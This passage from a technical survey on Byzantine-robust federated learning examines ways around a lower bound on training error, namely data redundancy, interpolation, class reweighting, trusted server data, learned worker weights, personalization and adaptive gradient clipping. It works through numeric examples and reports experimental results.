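4fL_max/(αμ) × ε

This bound implies exact convergence when ε is zero, but only if the share of Byzantine workers is small enough. The limit on that share is one third when all curvatures are equal and 1/21 when L_max/μ is 10. The bound is also loose: in the original ten-worker example it is 40, while the rule ends at 0, only 2 away from the best model.

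In the linear regression model of Toso and colleagues, more rounds and larger fresh batches can make the total error as small as desired if all honest workers have the same true parameters. If the parameters differ, an error of about κ times their mean squared distance remains.

### Giving several workers the same data

An operator who controls the data can create redundancy. Liu describes Draco, a method in which the server gives each data sample to r workers on average and uses an error-correcting code to recover the correct gradients. Draco tolerates up to (r − 1)/2 workers that send false gradients, so tolerating two requires r = 5, which matches the five sensors per direction in the map example. The workers then do about five times as much computation. Gupta and Vaidya reduce this computation by checking for false gradients only in randomly chosen rounds and removing any worker caught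 sending them.

Copying data across workers achieves exact recovery because honest workers with the same samples send the same gradients. This method suits a company that rents many machines to process its own dataset, but hospitals that join federated learning to keep their records private cannot use it.

### One model that fits every worker

Under interpolation, one model minimizes every honest loss, so honest gradients approach zero together. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their Theorem IV that training can then converge exactly. They assume that G = 0 and that the rule's expected squared error is at most c × (f/n) times the squared distance between honest vectors. If

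B² < 1/(60c × f/n)

then the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most a constant times

1/(1 − 60c(f/n)B²) × [σ√(MΔ₀(cf/n + 1/n)/T) + MΔ₀/T]

As before, σ² is the noise variance, M bounds how fast the gradient changes, and Δ₀ is the starting excess loss. Both terms in the brackets approach zero as T grows, so no error floor remains.

A small example shows why the liars lose their influence. Eight honest workers have losses cθ²/2, with curvature c = 1 for four of them and c = 3 for the other four. Their gradients are θ and 3θ, which are both zero at θ = 0. There are also two liars, and the server takes the median of all ten gradients. With so few liars, the median always lies between the smallest and largest honest gradients. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ therefore shrinks by 10% to 30% in every round, whatever the liars send.

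This works because the range that the median allows shrinks along with the honest gradients. Centered clipping with a fixed radius of 10 can instead stop at θ = 1.25, where the honest gradients add up to 20 and two Byzantine workers can cancel them by contributing −10 each. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore require a rule that adapts automatically as the honest vectors move closer together.

Interpolation also removes the error floor for other training methods. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes the momentum of weight matrices. Its error bound contains a term proportional to G. This term vanishes when G is zero, but otherwise tuning the learning rate cannot remove it. Gradient noise can still add to the error, although Ruan and colleagues proved that worker momentum reduces that part.

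### Whether large networks meet the condition

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the condition typically holds in realistic settings because modern networks are over-parameterized, with enough parameters to fit all the training data. Over-parameterization makes G = 0 plausible but does not guarantee it. If two hospitals give the same scan different diagnoses, no model that sees only the scan can fit both labels. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, also usually stops training before every worker's gradient on its own data reaches zero.

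Even when G is zero, a large B can prevent exact convergence. With 10% liars and c = 1, Theorem IV requires B² to be below about 0.17. The proof for Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule allows B² up to 3.5 with exact gradients, and no algorithm has a general guarantee once B² reaches 8.

Workers with unrelated data can easily exceed these limits. If the gradients of h honest workers at some model have equal lengths and are all perpendicular to each other, their variance is h − 1 times the squared length of their mean, so B² must be at least h − 1. With ten honest workers, B² is at least 9 and the breakdown point is at most 1/11. Adding one Byzantine worker brings the Byzantine fraction to 1/11, which is enough to reach the breakdown point.

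Suppose ten honest workers each have images of a different digit, and a Byzantine worker claims to have the same images of sevens as one of them, but with the label "one". A large network could fit the other nine workers' data together with either set of labels, so those workers don't help the server choose between them. Over-parameterization therefore makes interpolation easier to achieve but redundancy harder, because a network that can fit everything can also fit most workers' data while getting the rest wrong.

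Fitting the training data also does not ensure accuracy on new data. Many models may fit every honest worker's examples, and some will generalize better than others. While the honest gradients still differ, a robust rule's errors can push the model in directions that no honest training loss penalizes. Liars may therefore influence which of these models training reaches, even if the final honest gradient is zero.

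Theorem IV avoids the lower bound only for problems with G = 0 and a small enough B. The size of the network alone does not guarantee either condition.

### Reweighting classes

Instead of hoping that honest gradients agree, an operator can change the loss to make them more alike. Erbani and colleagues do this for label imbalance, with the class weights described in the previous section. If images of a given class are similar at every worker, worker i's gradient is approximately

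Σ pᵢ꜀ μ꜀

where the sum runs over the classes, pᵢ꜀ is the share of class c in the worker's data, and μ꜀ is the average gradient for that class. Multiplying the loss on each image by q꜀/pᵢ꜀ turns this into Σ q꜀ μ꜀, which is the same for every worker.

Suppose 90% of one hospital's scans are healthy, compared with 10% of another's. For one parameter, the average gradient is 1 for healthy scans and −1 for scans that show illness, so the hospitals' average gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. If both hospitals reweight their scans so that each type has half the total weight, both gradients become 0.

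The method needs a target distribution that every worker knows before training starts. The server can take this distribution from prior knowledge or estimate it from the class shares that workers report. The method doesn't require clean data or knowledge of how many workers are Byzantine.

Rare classes make the reweighted gradients less precise. If the first hospital has 100 scans, only ten show illness, and each of those counts five times as much as before. When gradients vary equally within each class, this raises the sampling variance of the hospital's gradient from 0.01 to about 0.028 times the variance of a single scan's gradient. Training longer on the same scans does not remove the resulting differences between hospitals, but more scans would reduce them.

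Reweighting also leaves differences within a class, such as those caused by different scanners, patient ages or diagnostic habits, and it cannot help a worker that has no images of some class. It avoids the original lower bound only if label shares account for all the differences between workers' data. Otherwise the same bound applies to the reweighted losses, with the values of G and B that remain after reweighting.

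### Trusted data at the server

The premise that the server learns about workers only from their messages no longer holds when the server has a clean dataset. Zeno (2019) scores each update on such a dataset and averages the updates with the best scores. FLTrust (2020) gives each worker a trust score and weights its update by that score.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, combine the two ideas in a method called Bant. In each round, the server:

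1. tries each worker's gradient separately and measures how much a step along it lowers the loss on the trusted data;
2. gives each worker a score in proportion to that improvement, or zero if the loss rises;
3. averages the new scores with the previous weights, so that one noisy gradient does not destroy an honest worker's standing;
4. updates the model, leaving out any gradient that raised the trusted loss in this round.

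Robust rules generally need an honest majority, but Bant needs only one honest worker. The server's trusted data can play that role.

Whether this helps depends on how well the trusted data represent the honest workers. In the ten-worker example with workers 1 to 8 honest, suppose the server's own data have a = 0. The gradients from workers 1 and 2 then raise the server's loss at any model near 0, and training ends at 0 instead of 2. If the server's data have a = 8, training ends at 8, even farther from the correct answer. A representative sample, with a quarter of its data at 8 and the rest at 0, leads to 2.

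In this small example, a server with representative data could find the best model without workers. The method is more useful when the trusted sample is too small to train a good model but large enough to judge updates. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) gives the example of a small regional hospital that would need years to collect enough training data.

Molodtsov and colleagues' guarantee reflects this dependence. For convex losses, its floor includes

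3G² + 4ζ(N)

where G² now limits the squared distance of every honest worker's gradient from the honest average, and ζ(N) is a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/N for N trusted samples. The proof also requires a value of B² of at most 1/12, defined in the same worker-by-worker way. The G² term does not shrink as liars become rarer, unlike the floor of order (f/n)G² that the best robust rules reach. Bant therefore offers protection against a lying majority, but its proof does not restore exact convergence when workers' data differ.

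Their most realistic test used electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with 100 records from a separate public dataset as the trusted data. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | Random label flips, 3 of 5 lie | IPM, 4 of 5 lie | ALIE, 2 of 5 lie |
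|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Centered clipping with NNM | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

SimBant, a variant, compares each worker's predictions on the trusted data with the server's. Both new methods still worked when four of the five hospitals lied, which no rule that assumes an honest majority can handle in general. The good results with external records suggest that the trusted sample does not have to come from the participating hospitals, at least for a condition that looks similar everywhere.

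Clean, representative data are often unavailable. Molodtsov and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic to expect a server to hold a representative sample of every worker's data, and note that collecting one would undermine the privacy that motivates federated learning. Bant accepts a sample from one source instead, but if that sample contains only adults' records, an honest children's hospital may lose its influence if its updates raise the loss on them.

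Trusted data can fully eliminate the error implied by the lower bound only if they contain enough information to determine which of the possible honest losses is the true one. A small or unrepresentative sample may still help detect crude attacks and improve accuracy.

### Accepting a different goal

Researchers can also drop the requirement that every honest worker has equal weight. Su and Vaidya's weighted goal, described earlier, allows an algorithm to ignore some honest workers. Gupta and Vaidya propose another goal, called weak resilience. With h honest workers, the total loss of at least h − f of them at the output must be no greater than the lowest possible total for all h. An algorithm can always achieve this if the losses are non-negative and the Byzantine workers are a minority.

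This guarantee holds without redundancy, but it is weak when workers differ greatly because it allows a wide range of models. In the ten-worker example, if workers 1 to 8 are honest, their lowest possible total loss is 48, at x = 2. The six workers at 0 have a total loss of 3x², which is at most 48 for any x between −4 and 4, so every model in that range qualifies.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026), the server learns the workers' weights along with the model. The method, FedLAW, minimizes the weighted average of the reported losses while limiting the size of each weight and the number of workers with a positive weight. Each round needs two exchanges. Workers first send gradients, which the server uses to compute a trial model. They then report their losses and gradients at that model, and the server uses these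 reports to adjust the weights before it updates the real model.

Minimizing over the weights favours workers that are easy to fit together. Suppose FedLAW must choose eight of the ten workers and weight them equally. Workers 3 to 10 have an average loss of 0 at their best model, while workers 1 to 8 have an average loss of 6 at theirs. Minimizing the objective therefore selects workers 3 to 10 and returns 0, even if workers 1 and 2 are the honest ones.

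The theory of Parsa and colleagues guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution to the weighted problem, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on heterogeneity. They also assume that no Byzantine worker's gradient is longer than the longest honest one, a limit they enforce approximately by clipping.

In tests with 200 workers, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with moderately different data and 40% of workers flipping labels, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. Against a version of ALIE, it only matched the strongest alternatives. The comparison included bucketing but not NNM, and none of the five attacks was mimic, which would test whether the learned weights favour a group enlarged by copies. The results therefore show that FedLAW performs better on typical problems, but not that it avoids the lower bound.

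### Giving workers their own models

Personalization changes the goal further, because each worker only needs a model that suits its own data. Unlike the server, an honest worker knows that its own data are genuine, so it can use them to decide how much to trust the shared model.

Suppose a worker estimates its best parameter from its own data, without bias and with variance v. The shared model is at a distance D from that parameter, because of other workers' different data, an attack or both. If the worker gives the shared model weight w and its own estimate weight 1 − w, its expected squared error is

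(1 − w)²v + w²D²

The best weight is v/(v + D²). With v = 1 and D = 1, the worker should weight the two equally, which halves its error from 1 to 0.5. If an attack raises D to 3, the best weight falls to 0.1 and the error rises to 0.9, slightly below the error of 1 from training alone.

The worker does not know D exactly, but it can compare several weights on data held out from training. A badly chosen weight can make the combined model worse than the worker's own model. Personalization limits the harm to each worker but does not make the shared model more accurate, and the lower bound still applies to that model. Workers with little data remain the most exposed because they depend most on the others.

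### Starting from a good model

Adaptive clipping keeps the original goal and all four premises but assumes a reasonable starting model. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which the server applies before a robust rule. The server sorts the gradients by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down. With ten workers (n) and two possible liars (f), it shortens the three longest.

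A fixed limit on gradient length would break the guarantees of robust rules. For example, if every worker sent the same vector of length 100 and the limit were 2, the output would be 98 away from that vector. ARC instead adjusts the limit to the received gradients, and it raises a rule's κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f). Because k is at least f, neither the limit nor the length of the rule's output ever exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient.

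Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) limits how far Byzantine workers can push the model in each round. If the honest gradients are small at the start and the learning rate is low enough, the model cannot move far into regions where those gradients become huge. The proof of the breakdown point relies on such regions, since it places one group's best model ever further away. Allouah and colleagues show that when the starting gradients are bounded, ARC can raise the breakdown point from 1/(2 + B²) to one half.

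The theorem on the size of ARC's error is much narrower. It shows that ARC can beat the general lower bound when the share of Byzantine workers is just below the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), where that bound grows without limit. For B² = 2, the breakdown point is one quarter. To guarantee an error of half the lower bound, the share must be within about 0.035% of that point, even with the most favourable starting model. With fewer than 2,880 workers, no share below one quarter is that close. Even at that share, the guaranteed upper limit on the squared gradient is still about 90G² or more.

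ARC does not restore exact convergence. In the ten-worker example, the median with ARC still ends at 0, because eight workers share that answer and clipping the other two gradients does not change the majority.

The practical gains are much larger than one would expect from this theorem. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with ten honest workers and one Byzantine worker, using NNM before the trimmed mean or the geometric median. At α = 0.1, ARC raised the worst accuracy across five attacks from below 65% to just under 98%. When the data were split even more unevenly, the worst accuracy rose from about 15% to above 85%. On CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, and α = 0.075, ARC raised the geometric median's worst accuracy from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% for plain averaging without Byzantine workers.

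They also tested the effect of the starting model by multiplying its initial parameters by factors of up to five. ARC's advantage shrank noticeably at a factor of four and disappeared at five, where accuracy fell to about 10% with or without it. Plain averaging with no Byzantine workers did similarly badly at five, so the poor starting model made the task hard even without an attack.
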